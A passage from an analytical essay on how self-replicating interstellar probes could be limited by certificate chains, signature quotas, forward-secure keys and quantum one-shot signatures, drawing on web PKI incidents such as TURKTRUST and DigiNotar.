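The reference mission's first star is about 240,000 times as far away as Mars at its most distant. Some of the engineering would still work at that distance. Probes could check certificate chains on their own, and the links would be predictable, because the stars move slowly and the origin has the flight plan. Smailes and colleagues rely on the same predictability to argue that ordinary internet methods can work between planets.

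Certificate size, a serious concern on today's narrow space links, would hardly matter. Roşu and Graur measured a basic certificate with an ML-DSA-44 key and signature at 3,894 bytes, so a chain of twenty would total about 78 kilobytes.

Lost messages would be a bigger problem. The transport protocol in the simulation resends any piece that does not arrive. If parent probes stayed behind as relays 10 light-years apart, each resend would add 20 years. An origin would do better to send every message several times at the start.

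The distributed arrangement is poorly suited to interstellar probes. It works at Mars because many machines there can reach one another quickly, and the authority can be a separate machine from the ones it serves. A newly reached star has one probe, and the nearest other probe may be 10 light-years away. Putting an authority in every segment of that network would make each probe its own authority. This would eliminate the wait for permission, but the same machine would both request permission and grant it.

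Yasmin and colleagues can also assume that their authorities know whom they are dealing with. There are few space agencies, and one that supplied false certificates would risk fines, sanctions and damage to its reputation. Those risks would not deter whoever captured a probe, and nobody at the origin has built or inspected any probe made after launch. Probes would also need certificates that last far longer than the one to three years Yasmin and colleagues expect for satellites, because a probe's copies are ready only 150 years after the probe leaves its parent.

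The most important difference may be where the hardware is made. The signing modules in today's satellites come from factories on Earth, where an inspector can examine the production line, but probe 12 builds 12-A's signing module. Letting each new probe generate its own key pair protects the private key only if the parent builds a trustworthy module. Whoever controls probe 12's factory could build a module that generates predictable keys, and so work out 12-A's private key without extracting it.

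Smailes and colleagues concede that high-security users may prefer a central authority despite the delay. This would be workable for an operator on Mars, since a check with Earth would usually take less than an hour, or about two weeks when the Sun is in the way. The operator could reserve such checks for the most sensitive commands. The case for central control is at least as strong for replication licensing, because one false certificate could start a line of probes that never stops copying itself.

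In the reference mission, licences from the origin arrive in time only through hop 8, even if probes request them early. To maintain the mission's pace after hop 8, the origin would have to let probes create issuers, and it could limit how they use that power only through restrictions set in advance.

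## Intermediate certificates on the web: their limits and failures

Websites already depend on restrictions of this kind. A certificate authority normally keeps its root key offline and uses it to certify a few intermediate keys, which sign the certificates of individual websites. An intermediate certificate grants the power to issue certificates and limits that power, as the certificate for a probe's delegated key would. These certificates use the X.509 format. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), usually called RFC 5280, gives the internet's standard procedure for checking a chain of them.

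### From the origin to one licence

Suppose the origin certifies probe 12 at launch. In the reference mission, probe 12 finishes building a copy, 12-A, in year 150, 12-A finishes 12-A-B in year 300, and 12-A-B finishes 12-A-B-A in year 450. That last copy stays switched off until its verifier accepts a licence. In X.509 terms, the licence is the last certificate in the chain, and a depth limit is a "path length".

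| Field | Certificate for 12 | Certificate for 12-A | Certificate for 12-A-B | Licence for 12-A-B-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer, whose key signs | Origin | 12 | 12-A | 12-A-B |
| Public key inside | 12's | 12-A's | 12-A-B's | 12-A-B-A's |
| May sign certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Path length | 2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Names allowed further down | 12-… | 12-A-… | 12-A-B-… | None |
| Permitted use | Licensing copies | Licensing copies | Licensing copies | Activating one copy |
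| Valid, in years since launch | 0–500 | 150–500 | 300–500 | 450–500 |
| Digest of building instructions | No | No | No | Yes |

The verifier starts with the origin's name and the public half of the root key. It also keeps a count of the levels left, which starts at the number of certificates in the chain, here four. It then takes the certificates in order and does the following with each:

1. Check the signature with the current public key.
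2. Check that today's date falls within the validity period and that nobody has revoked the certificate.
3. Check that the issuer is the party it expects, and that the subject's name is one that the earlier certificates allow.
4. If another certificate follows, check that this one has the flag that permits issuing. A missing flag counts as a no.
5. Check that at least one level is left, and subtract one. If the certificate's own path length is lower than the result, use that instead.
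6. Check that the permitted uses of the key include signing certificates.
7. Narrow the list of allowed names, and take the subject's name and public key as the ones to expect next.

The verifier rejects the whole chain if any check fails. In the example, the count falls from four to three at the first certificate, which then lowers it to two. The next two certificates bring it to one and then zero. The licence still passes, because the last certificate in a chain doesn't use up a level. But if 12-A-B tried to make 12-A-B-A an issuer, any licence that 12-A-B-A signed would fail at step 5. 12-A couldn't prevent this by writing a path length of 50 into the certificate for 12-A-B, because the verifier only ever lowers the count. Each certificate can likewise narrow the list of allowed names but not widen it.

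All of this depends on the verifier having the right root key. The standard assumes that the key arrived by some trustworthy route outside the procedure. A web browser gets its root keys from the company that makes the browser. Probe 12-A gets its copy from probe 12, so anyone who captured probe 12 could substitute a different root key and sign everything below it.

### Depth without breadth

A depth limit is easy to enforce because every level of delegation adds a certificate that the verifier can see. No single chain shows how many copies one probe has licensed. Whether 12-A-B signs two licences or two million, each has the same three certificates above it and passes verification.

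Suppose a probe's certificate has a depth limit of ten. If the probe and all its descendants make two copies each, as planned, it will end up with 4,094 descendants. If they make ten each, it will end up with 111 billion, more than Wiley's figure for filling the galaxy, and every chain will still pass a verifier's length check.

Name restrictions come closer to limiting how many machines a probe can license. The origin could allow probe 12 to certify only the names 12-A and 12-B, so a licence for 12-C would fail. But a captor could give the name 12-A to a thousand machines, each with its own key. Cooper requires an authority to keep each name for a single holder, but a verifier looking at one chain can't tell whether the issuer has obeyed that rule. Printing "copy 1 of 2" on the licence has the same weakness, because a dishonest signer can print it on any number of licences.

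The standard also lets any community define its own fields and mark them critical. A verifier that doesn't recognise a critical field must reject the certificate. An origin could use one such field for the digest of the building instructions and another for a limit such as "at most two copies". The verifier could read the limit, but enforcing it requires either a memory of earlier signatures that the captor can't erase or a key that stops working after a set number of uses.

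The web's rule for name restrictions would be dangerous on a probe. A restriction applies only to names of the type it specifies, so a certificate with no name of that type passes. A probe's verifier should instead reject any licence whose name is missing or in an unexpected form.

The other detail is that the standard exempts self-issued certificates, in which the issuer and subject have the same name, from path length limits and name restrictions (although name restrictions do apply if the certificate comes last). This lets an authority replace its own key without using up a level. But a captor who controls 12-A-B, whose path length is zero, can sign a certificate for a new key under the same name, then use that key to certify another, without end. If each new machine held one of these keys, every machine could license copies while posing as 12-A-B. A licensing scheme should therefore count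 every certificate, although a probe would then lose a level each time it replaced its key.

Software libraries test these rules with sample chains. In one set from the source code of Pigweed, Google's toolkit for small embedded devices, an intermediate with a path length of one can have two certificates after it, but not three. Another chain is acceptable only because a self-signed certificate in the middle doesn't count toward the limit.

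### Expiry and the probe's clock

The machine running the procedure has to supply the current date as an input, so a probe must get it from an onboard clock.

Even an accurate clock on a moving probe falls behind the origin's calendar, because time passes more slowly on board. At a tenth of light speed, a hop that lasts 100 years at home lasts 100 × √(1 − 0.1²) = 99.5 years on the probe. The clock loses about half a year per hop, or about ten years over 20 hops if each copy sets its clock by its parent's. A probe with a slow clock accepts certificates after they have expired. The problem is minor, because the probe can use its speed to correct the clock.

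A captor can set the clock back. The origin could broadcast signed dates, and a signing module that had received the date 400 could then reject any earlier date. But at hop 10 each broadcast is already 100 years old when it arrives, and a captor can stop later ones from reaching the module. An isotope sealed inside the module could serve as a clock, since no captor can change its decay rate. But the parent's factory builds the module, so a captor there could seal in a fresh sample and start the new clock at any date.

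Expiry is more useful against mutation. Every certificate in a chain must be valid on the day of the check, so when probe 12's certificate expires in year 500, the probe and all its descendants lose their licensing power, whatever dates the descendants have written into their own certificates. Setting the date by a vote among several separate clocks would make this fairly robust against random faults.

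Under the same rule, the origin must give early probes very long-lived certificates. Probe 12 finishes its copies in year 150, but its certificate must last at least until year 450 for the verifier to accept the licence in the example. Anyone who steals its key in year 160 can use it for at least another 290 years. For an expansion of 20 hops, the certificate would have to last about three thousand years. The verifier could instead check whether each certificate was valid when its holder signed the next one, and the certificate for probe 12 could then expire in year 150. But the signer supplies the date of signing, so a thief could backdate a signature to year 149. It would be safer for probe 12 to destroy its key once its copies are licensed, but a captured probe would not do so.

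The web is moving towards much shorter certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, proposed in *Voting Period Begins* to cut the maximum for website certificates from 398 days to 47. The ballot passed, according to Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*, and the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026. It drops to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A stolen key then becomes useless within weeks, even if nobody notices the theft. A probe in flight for a century can't renew its certificate every 47 days unless it signs the renewal itself.

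X.509 defines a certificate's validity period as the time for which the issuer promises to keep track of whether the certificate is still good. For devices that keep one certificate for life, the standard uses the last second of the year 9999 to mean "no expiry". An issuer that will stop keeping track before then must ensure that no valid chain to the certificate remains. An origin could perhaps keep such records for thousands of years, but distant probes would always receive them late.

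### Browsers that ignored the issuing flag

These limits have no effect if the verifier doesn't check them. In *IE SSL Vulnerability* (August 2002), Benham, better known as Moxie Marlinspike, showed that Microsoft's Internet Explorer did not properly check the flag that permits a certificate's holder to issue other certificates. Anyone with an ordinary certificate for one website could use its key to sign a certificate for any other. In Benham's example, the owner of thoughtcrime.org signs a certificate for amazon.com, and the browser accepts it without a warning.

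Internet Explorer 5 and 5.5 ignored the flag. Version 6 rejected the chain if the certificate explicitly denied the power to issue and marked that field as critical, but it treated a missing field as permission, and VeriSign, one of the large authorities, usually left the field out. Netscape 4 and Mozilla checked correctly. Tenable's *CVE-2002-0862* lists other affected Microsoft products, including versions of Windows from 98 to XP and Outlook Express for Mac. Pidgorny (2002) replied to Benham that Microsoft and VeriSign already knew about the problem and that Microsoft had no plan to fix it.

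On a probe, this fault would let any licence holder issue further licences without limit. A mutation could cause it by removing a single check, and normal operation would never reveal it, because the verifier would still accept every genuine licence. A parent could find the fault by testing its offspring's verifier with deliberately bad licences, like Pigweed's sample chains, and refusing to activate the offspring if any passed. This would catch random faults in the offspring, but not a flaw in the original design, which parent and offspring would share. Web users in 2002 could avoid the flaw by switching to Netscape, but a probe may have no other verifier to use.

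### TURKTRUST's accidental issuers

In August 2011, the Turkish authority TURKTRUST mistakenly gave two customers the power to issue certificates for any website. TURKTRUST explained the mistake in a message, to which Andrews (2013) replied in *A few technical details about the case by TURKTRUST*. Staff had copied the certificate templates from the live system to a test system and added two templates there with the issuing flag switched on. They later copied the test set back to the live system. On 8 August, the live system used the wrong templates for two ordinary customers. Two days later, a request failed because another template was missing, so staff replaced the whole set. That fixed the fault, but nobody noticed the two certificates, and TURKTRUST passed an outside audit in November.

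One customer asked TURKTRUST to revoke its certificate before using it. The other used its certificate on a webmail server for over a year, then moved the certificate and its key to a firewall that inspected staff web traffic. Once it had an issuing key, the firewall automatically created certificates for whatever sites the staff visited. Ozarar (2013), writing for TURKTRUST in *Latest Update*, concluded that the firewall had probably made a false Google certificate on 21 December 2012, the day its inspection feature went live, and that malice was very unlikely.

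In an announcement that Muffett reproduced in *Enhancing digital certificate security*, Google dated the discovery to 24 December, more than sixteen months after the mistake, and warned that intermediate certificates "carry the full authority of the CA".

The TurkTrust case is a good model of what a mutated probe might do. An accidental error created the power to issue certificates, and a machine used that power because of its ordinary programming, with no attacker involved. Coates (2013), reviewing the case for Mozilla in *Revoking Trust in Two TurkTrust Certificates*, also worried that the keys had not been protected as intermediate keys should be. That would not be surprising, since neither customer had asked for an intermediate certificate.

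Either of the limits described above could have contained the error. If TURKTRUST's own intermediate certificate had carried a path length of zero, browsers would have rejected anything the customers signed. One reader who commented on Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) wanted to confine TURKTRUST to addresses ending in .tr, which would have blocked the Google certificate. An authority loses nothing by having a path length of zero if it doesn't need to create further issuers. Among probes, only the next-to-last generation could have that limit, because every earlier generation must create probes that can themselves sign.

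TURKTRUST's first remedy was to compare each new certificate with the policy for its type. Andrews, of the security company Symantec, objected that a bad template might come with a matching bad policy, so the comparison would find nothing wrong. Andrews suggested an alarm for any certificate with the issuing flag switched on, whatever the template specified, and TURKTRUST revised its description of the check. Similarly, a probe that compares its offspring with a stored pattern will miss an error in the pattern itself, so the check needs a rule that doesn't come from the same copy.

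### Making the module sign at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its keys in hardware security modules, the web's closest equivalent to a probe's signing module. The modules were in a physically secured room, but in July 2011 an intruder used them to sign hundreds of false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the break-in for the Dutch government.

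The intruder got in through outdated web servers on 17 June and reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder first tried to sign certificates the next day and first succeeded on 10 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them, valid for all of Google's main addresses, to intercept traffic for weeks. The victims' browsers contacted DigiNotar to check the certificate, which left records of 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran.

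The investigation found no sign that a key had left the modules. A module could sign only with a key that staff had activated with smartcards. But several of DigiNotar's authorities automatically signed new lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals, so their keys had to stay active. The intruder had full control of the servers allowed to request signatures. One script found on a server contained lists of 113 signing requests, and the modules could not distinguish such requests from genuine ones.

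The surviving evidence doesn't completely rule out that the intruder extracted the key. The modules erased their logs whenever they lost power, DigiNotar had not stored copies elsewhere, and odd file dates suggest that the intruder tried to use the modules directly. However, the intruder probably never had a copy of the key and didn't need one to make certificates on DigiNotar's own server. They made another 124 there on 18 July, eight days after the first success, when a copy of the key would have let them do so on their own computer with no risk of discovery.

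A perfectly sealed signing module on a probe would be open to the same misuse, unless the module itself limited what it would sign.

One of DigiNotar's keys, which belonged to an authority that certified payment terminals for shops, seems to have escaped misuse. The intruder had also broken into this authority's server and installed password-cracking tools, but according to DigiNotar, the smartcard that activates the key stayed in a vault throughout. Hoogstraaten and colleagues excluded only this authority from suspicion. A probe that makes two copies in 50 years could likewise keep its key inactive almost all the time. But a probe has no employee to fetch a card from a vault, so it would need a mechanism on board to activate the key, and a captor could operate that mechanism too.

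None of the 333 false certificates that the investigators recovered had the issuing flag, so after losing access the intruder couldn't use them to make more that would work with software that respects the flag. The investigators couldn't examine the other 198, and they found no technical barrier that would have stopped the intruder from creating an issuer. Many of the false certificates had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", but these names didn't enable them to issue others. Someone who captured a probe would want the flag above all, and a module that routinely creates issuers would have to grant it.

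DigiNotar also struggled to find out what its modules had signed. The logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had deleted records. The investigators found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. They thought the software could have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. After discovering the intrusion on 19 July, DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed the matter was over, but it had missed the Google certificate. On 1 September it began treating every certificate as revoked unless its records showed the certificate was genuine. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

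An origin that learned of a misused key would face the same choice. It could repudiate everything below that key, including honest descendants, or it could send a list of the descendants it still trusted. The list would omit every honest probe whose first report had not yet reached home.

### What the web has and a probe lacks

Both false Google certificates were signed with keys that browsers trusted, so they would have passed the standard checks. Chrome caught them because Google had also given it a list of the authorities that really sign for Google's sites. DigiNotar's Google certificate was discovered on 28 August 2011, when a Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a support forum. Discovery therefore required a verifier that the attacker did not control and a person who noticed the warning and could tell others. An attacker who captures a probe also controls its verifier, and no neighbour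 is close enough to notice.

Since then, the web has added Certificate Transparency, a system from 2013 in which authorities record new certificates in public logs that anyone can search. Website owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs also partly make up for the weakness of path length, because they can reveal how many certificates a key has signed. Intermediate certificates needed this kind of disclosure too. Princeton CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates* criticized the fact that authorities did not have to disclose all the intermediates they had issued. It also cited a warning by the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm that a government could force a local authority to create an intermediate certificate for surveillance.

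Probes could report every licence home for the origin to log, but a captor could falsify these reports, just as it could falsify audit trails. Verifiers could require a receipt from the log before allowing a build, but a receipt from home would take as long to arrive as a licence from home, so there would be no reason to delegate. Keeping the log on the probe would avoid that delay, but would let a captor write the receipts itself.

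Recent changes to the web's rules have mostly narrowed what an intermediate key is for:

- CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-092* (2025) proposed phasing out a special kind of intermediate that signs only the preliminary certificates that authorities submit to the public logs.
- Since 15 June 2026, any new intermediate that Chrome trusts must serve only to identify websites, according to Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome’s Root Program Policy v1.8*. The same restriction reaches new website certificates in March 2027.
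- In CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion Period Begins* (2026), one participant noted that Mozilla and Microsoft have similar rules and that Apple is preparing one, and concluded that the time for new multi-purpose intermediates has passed.

None of these changes limits how many certificates an intermediate may sign. But using each key for only one purpose would suit a probe well, since it adds almost no burden. A key that licenses copies should not also be able to sign software updates or orders to other probes, so that anyone who steals it gains only one kind of power.

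Enforcing the new rules still depends on outsiders to find violations. On 10 July 2026, the team that manages Chrome's list of trusted roots told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that some of its intermediates broke the single-purpose rule, as clopez (2026) reported in *Firmaprofesional*. The authority checked and confirmed that seven of them did.

Once somebody finds a bad certificate, browser makers can act quickly. Google blocked TURKTRUST's first mistaken intermediate the day after Chrome detected the false certificate, and the second a day later. Mozilla's *Mis-issued TURKTRUST certificates* (2013) lists updates for Firefox, Thunderbird and SeaMonkey, with the fix dated 8 January 2013. If a probe at hop 10 sent home evidence of a misused key, the order to block the key would take 200 years to come back. By then, a captured probe at the same star would have six descendants if it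 kept to the mission's normal pace. The order could stop honest verifiers from accepting the stolen key, but the captured probe and its descendants could ignore it.

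## Signing keys that work only a set number of times

A web certificate can limit how many generations of certificates follow it, but not how many certificates its holder signs. Some signature schemes have a built-in count of signatures. If the count were truly part of the key, a captured probe would run out of licences no matter who controlled it. But most of these schemes were designed to protect an honest signer from outsiders, whereas a quota has to prevent the signer from exceeding it.

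### Delegation by warrant

Masahiro Mambo, Keisuke Usuda and Eiji Okamoto introduced proxy signatures in 1996 for cases such as a manager who wants a deputy to sign documents during a long trip. In full delegation, the manager gives the deputy the private key itself. In partial delegation, the manager gives the deputy a new key calculated from the private key, and the deputy cannot use it to recover the original. In delegation by warrant, the manager signs a statement naming the deputy and describing what the deputy may sign, and the deputy attaches it to every signature.

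A probe's certificate is a warrant in this sense. It can confine probe 12 to licensing 12-A and 12-B from approved instructions, and some later proxy schemes let a deputy appoint further deputies. A warrant can also state how many times the deputy may sign, but like a web certificate, it can't enforce that limit. Amos, Georgiou and colleagues (2020), in *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication*, explain that no ordinary key can enforce it either, because the deputy still has the information it used to sign once and can use it again.

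### One-time signatures and Merkle trees

Hash-based signatures give the holder a limited number of keys, each safe to use only once. They need only a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number, like the digest in a licence, and is infeasible to reverse.

Leslie Lamport described the simplest version in 1979. To prepare to sign one bit, the signer picks two secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each. Revealing the first number signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. A verifier hashes the revealed number and compares the result with the published hash. Signing a 256-bit digest takes 256 such pairs. If each number is 32 bytes long, the private key takes up 16 kilobytes and each signature takes up 8.

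A four-bit example shows why each key can safely sign only one message. A signer who signs 0110 reveals one number from each of four pairs. If the signer then uses the same key for 1010, both numbers in each of the first two pairs become public. Anyone can then recombine the revealed numbers to sign 0010 or 1110, neither of which the signer approved.

Ralph Merkle, later Freitas's co-author, found a way to put many one-time keys under one short public key. Suppose there are four, with public halves P1 to P4. The signer hashes each to get the leaves L1 to L4, hashes L1 with L2 to get A, hashes L3 with L4 to get B, and hashes A with B to get the root of the tree. Only this root needs to go into a certificate. A signature made with the third key contains the one-time signature, P3, L4 and A, and the verifier does the following:

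1. Check the one-time signature against P3.
2. Hash P3 to get L3.
3. Hash L3 with L4 to get B.
4. Hash A with B, and compare the result with the root.

The signer cannot add a fifth key later, because it would have to lead to the same root. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one hash to each signature.

According to NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS*, the agency approved two standard forms, XMSS and LMS, in October 2020. Both save space by replacing Lamport's pairs with chains. For example, the signer hashes a secret number 255 times and publishes the result. To sign the value 100, the signer reveals the number reached after 100 hashes, and the verifier hashes it another 155 times to check that it matches the published result. Since anyone could hash the revealed number once more to change the signed value from 100 to 101, the signer also signs a checksum that falls as the value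 rises. In one version of LMS, 34 chains replace Lamport's 256 pairs.

These standards were designed for signing many messages, such as software updates, rather than for rationing signatures. The smallest standard LMS tree has 32 leaves, and the smallest XMSS tree 1,024. A probe with a quota of two would need a smaller tree or a certificate under which verifiers accept only the first two leaves. Either way, the certificate must set the quota, because a captured factory could otherwise give 12-A a tree with a thousand leaves.

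Each leaf should also sign a single statement that both licenses a copy and certifies the root of that copy's own tree. If the licence and the certificate used separate leaves, every probe would need four, and a captor could use all four to create issuers.

### The largest possible lineage

With a quota and a depth limit together, the origin can calculate the largest number of machines that one launched probe can lead to. Let q be the number of licences per key and g the number of further generations. The lineage, including the launched probe, has at most

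N = 1 + q + q² + … + qᵍ = (qᵍ⁺¹ − 1) / (q − 1)

machines, for q greater than 1. With two licences per key and ten further generations, N is 2¹¹ − 1, or 2,047. (In X.509 terms, the launched probe's certificate would have a path length of nine, because the last generation issues nothing.) If the launched probe is generation 0 and someone captures a probe at generation k, g − k replaces g in the formula. A probe captured at generation four has six generations left and so commands at most 127 machines, itself included.

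| Generation captured | Further generations | Machines at 2 licences per key | At 3 per key | At 10 per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,047 | 88,573 | 11,111,111,111 |
| 1 | 9 | 1,023 | 29,524 | 1,111,111,111 |
| 4 | 6 | 127 | 1,093 | 1,111,111 |
| 7 | 3 | 15 | 40 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plan had already assigned all 127 machines to that branch, so the captor takes over part of the expansion but cannot enlarge it. This limit is less reassuring when the plan is larger. Reaching Wiley's 100 billion stars by doubling would take 36 further generations, and whoever captured the first probe would then have a valid quota of 137 billion machines.

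The formula counts only machines whose verifiers work, and it assumes that nobody uses a leaf twice.

### Using a leaf twice

A one-time key can produce more than one signature, so the signer must make sure it is used only once. The IETF, the body that writes internet standards, has a draft on managing these schemes that describes the private key as a finite collection of one-time keys. The signer must keep a record of which ones remain. Both the keys and the record are ordinary data, so a captor with access to them can copy or change them.

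A captor could save the contents of probe 12's signing module in year 140, let the module license 12-A and 12-B in year 150, and then restore the saved contents. The module would again have two unused leaves and could license two more machines. A captor who copies the key to other computers doesn't need to restore anything. Two different licences signed with the same leaf prove cheating, but only to someone who has both. A shared record of used licences would reveal the reuse, but verifiers 10 light-years apart can't keep one up to date.

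If a captor uses every leaf five times, each key licenses ten copies. The probe captured at generation four then commands up to 1,111,111 machines instead of 127. The depth limit still holds, but the captor can exceed ten copies per key by reusing leaves more often.

Reuse can also happen by accident. If the power fails after the module has signed but before it has updated its record, the module will use the same leaf again. A careful design updates the record first, so a power failure wastes a leaf instead of repeating one. But a probe with only two leaves would then lose half its offspring to one fault. One spare leaf per key would prevent that, but it would also raise the maximum lineage from 2,047 machines to 88,573, because a captor could use every spare.

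Redundant storage makes the problem worse. Freitas's six memory stores protect the building instructions well because those should never change, but a record of used leaves has to change, so an old copy is dangerous even if it contains no errors. A probe that repairs a damaged module from a backup may restore an earlier count.

Reusing a key also helps outsiders who have never seen the private key to forge signatures. Two Lamport signatures on random 256-bit digests leave about 128 pairs with only one value revealed, and a forger would need about 2¹²⁸ tries to find a false licence whose digest uses only revealed values. A third signature cuts that to about 2⁶⁴ tries, and a fourth to about 2³², which an ordinary computer can manage quickly.

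NIST requires users of XMSS and LMS to generate keys and signatures in hardware modules that do not export the private key. The rule, quoted in wolfSSL's *Special Rules for LMS and XMSS*, also requires a high level of physical protection and software that users cannot freely modify. Thales TCT's *Quantum-Resistant Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* notes that owners therefore cannot back up a key by copying it to a second module. After complaints, NIST is revising the rule to allow export with safeguards.

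The ban suits a probe better than a company. If a probe's only module fails in flight, the probe can't license any copies and its line ends, but the origin may prefer that to a duplicated key. The origin could also give each probe two modules with one leaf each, so that one failure would prevent only one of the two copies.

A cap on the number of signatures would be valuable if the key stayed inside a sealed module. DigiNotar's intruder apparently never extracted a key, but could request signatures and obtained at least 531 certificates. A module with two leaves would have produced at most two. But NIST considers these schemes suitable only where the owner can carefully control how the private key is used, which the owner of a captured probe cannot do. The limit on copies then depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

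A newer scheme, *Jevil* (Kobeissi, 2026), penalises overuse without relying on hardware. The public key fixes a maximum number of signatures, and anyone who has one more than that can calculate the entire private key, much as two points determine a straight line but one does not. Even a signer who chooses the public key dishonestly cannot avoid the penalty. A merchant or a bank would have good reason to fear it, but a captor who wants more probes would not, because a verifier that sees only the extra licence would still accept it, and publishing the key would let others sign licences too.

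### Erasing old keys

A signer can protect signatures it has already made by destroying the keys that made them. In 1999, Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a scheme for this, which they called forward-secure. The public key stays the same, but the signer replaces the private key at the end of each period, and every signature includes the period in which the signer made it.

To move to the next period, the signer squares each number in the private key, divides by a large number that is the product of two primes, and keeps the remainder. With the number 33 from the earlier RSA example, a secret of 5 becomes 25, and then 31. The signer erases each secret after computing the next. A thief who finds the 31 can square it to get every later secret, but recovering earlier ones requires finding square roots, which is infeasible with large numbers unless the thief knows the two primes. A large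 quantum computer could find the primes. Hash-based schemes can get the same protection by using a hash to derive each one-time secret from the previous one, then erasing the previous one.

Forward security would prevent backdated signatures, because a thief cannot steal the earlier keys once probe 12 has erased them. Verifiers could then safely accept anything the probe signed before its certificate expired, and the certificate could expire in year 150 instead of lasting for centuries. The origin could also keep trusting the descendants that probe 12 licensed before its capture.

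Erasing old keys does not protect the current key or later ones. In the reference mission, a parent certifies a probe's key before the probe departs, and the probe uses that key 150 years later, when its copies are ready. Anyone who captures the probe in between can sign with the key. Also, nobody at a distance can confirm that a probe has erased a key.

### Quantum tokens

Keys can be copied and restored because they are data, but no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally changes it. Ben-David and Sattath (2016), in *Quantum Tokens for Digital Signatures*, used these facts to design a token that signs one message of the holder's choice. Someone with n tokens cannot sign more than n messages.

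A toy version uses strings of four bits. The issuer secretly chooses the set 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1100. A second set, 0000, 0010, 0001 and 0011, contains every string that has an even number of 1s in common with each string in the first. The token is a quantum state that combines all four strings of the first set. Measuring it directly gives one of those strings at random, which signs a 0. Applying a standard transformation before measuring gives a string from the second set, which signs a 1. The string 0000 is in both sets, so it doesn't count as a signature. Either measurement destroys the token, so the holder never gets a string from each set. Real tokens use much longer strings, and signing a message takes one such state per bit.

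Tokens would solve the main problem with licences signed in advance, which is that they have to name machines that don't yet exist. An origin could launch a probe with 2,046 tokens. The probe would use two to license its copies and give each copy 1,022, and the lineage would end at 2,047 machines. A thief who took every token could choose what to sign but could not make more tokens.

*A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (2025) points out that nothing prevents the party that mints tokens from issuing as many as it likes. That is acceptable if the mint stays at the origin, but the last tokens would then have to survive for the whole expansion. If probes instead minted tokens for the probes they build, anyone who captured a mint could issue tokens without limit. Shmueli's scheme in *Semi-Quantum Tokenized Signatures* lets an issuer without a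 quantum computer help an untrusted receiver create its own token by exchanging ordinary messages. But if the issuer were at the origin, that exchange would take as long as requesting a licence.

### One-shot signatures

Amos and colleagues proposed a stronger kind of key that needs no trusted mint. Anyone with a quantum computer can create a one-shot key, but even its creator can sign only one message with it.

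The construction uses a special hash function for which many inputs give the same output. The signer prepares a quantum state that combines all possible inputs, calculates the hash of the whole combination, and measures only the output. The result, y, becomes the public key, and the state now combines only the inputs whose hash is y. To sign a 0, the signer steers the state towards inputs that begin with 0 and measures it to get one such input. A verifier with an ordinary computer checks that the input begins with 0 and that its hash is y. Signing both a 0 and a 1 would produce two inputs with the same hash, and the function is designed to make such pairs infeasible to find. To sign a longer message, the signer repeats the whole process for each bit.

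One-shot keys would remove the need to trust a probe's signing hardware. A captor who controlled probe 12's factory could learn an ordinary private key made for 12-A, but even a captor who creates a one-shot key can't use it twice or copy it. A probe could also use up its key by signing a meaningless final message, which would give the origin evidence that the key can never license anything again.

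Amos and colleagues also describe budget signatures, which come close to a cap on population. Each public key carries a total, which its holder can split between two new keys as long as their shares together do not exceed it. For probes, the total could count machines. A probe with a budget of 127 would count one for itself and sign a single statement dividing the other 126 between its two copies, and every verifier in the chain would check the addition. An even split gives each copy 63, which matches the formula for two licences per key and five further generations. The probe could instead give 100 to the copy headed for a dense cluster of stars and 26 to the other, so the origin would not have to guess at launch which branches will thrive.

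### Whether quantum keys could exist on a probe

The mathematical case for one-shot signatures was in doubt until recently. Amos and colleagues gave a security proof that later turned out to contain an error, and the proof was withdrawn, although nobody found an attack on the scheme. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, built a different version and proved it secure under three assumptions:

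- One-way functions exist that resist even very large attacks.
- A problem called learning with errors, which amounts to solving many equations that each contain a small random error, is hard.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and similarly resistant. This means scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled one came from.

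The scheme also needs someone to generate a public scrambled program honestly. The origin could do this before launch, but a captured parent could still give its offspring a false version, just as it could give them a false root key.

The engineering of one-shot signatures is further behind than the theory. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) gives explicit quantum circuits for creating a key, signing and verifying, but concludes that efficient and secure tools for quantum obfuscation are still missing. According to *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), one-shot signatures also require a large quantum computer that can correct its own errors.

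For a probe, storage may be the hardest part. The parent has to sign the new probe's public key before departure, so the quantum state behind that key must survive the flight and the construction that follows. In 2015, a team led from the Australian National University reported that nuclear spins in a cooled crystal had kept their quantum state for six hours, among the longest times measured. A 100-year flight is about 146,000 times as long. Creating the key on arrival would not avoid the problem, because someone with a valid key would still have to sign it, so the parent's key would have to last through the flight instead.

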